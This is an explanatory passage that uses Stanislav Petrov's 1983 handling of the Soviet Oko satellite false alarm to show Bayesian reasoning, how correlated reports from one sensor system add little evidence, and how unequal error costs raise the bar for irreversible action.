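On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to make such a decision. He was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the satellite system that watched for nuclear attacks (US National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). The system was supposed to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to respond (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*).

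Oko reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the reports mainly because a real American attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five. In terms of Bayes' rule, seeing only five was improbable if the attack was real. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five then divides the odds of an attack by 50.

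The four later reports added little evidence because they came from the same satellite system as the first. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, the cause was sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds. This could happen even with working satellites, and one cause could produce several apparent launches.

Petrov also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed no missiles. At first this was weak evidence of a false alarm, because the radar could not have detected missiles until some minutes later. Waiting would have made the evidence much stronger, but it would also have used up the extra warning time the satellites were meant to provide.

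The possible mistakes had very different consequences. Retaliating against an attack that did not exist would have started a nuclear war and could not have been undone. Waiting would have shortened the time to respond to a real attack, but the first missiles would have landed with or without retaliation. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, retaliating requires very strong evidence, and a few reports from one doubtful sensor are far from enough. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.
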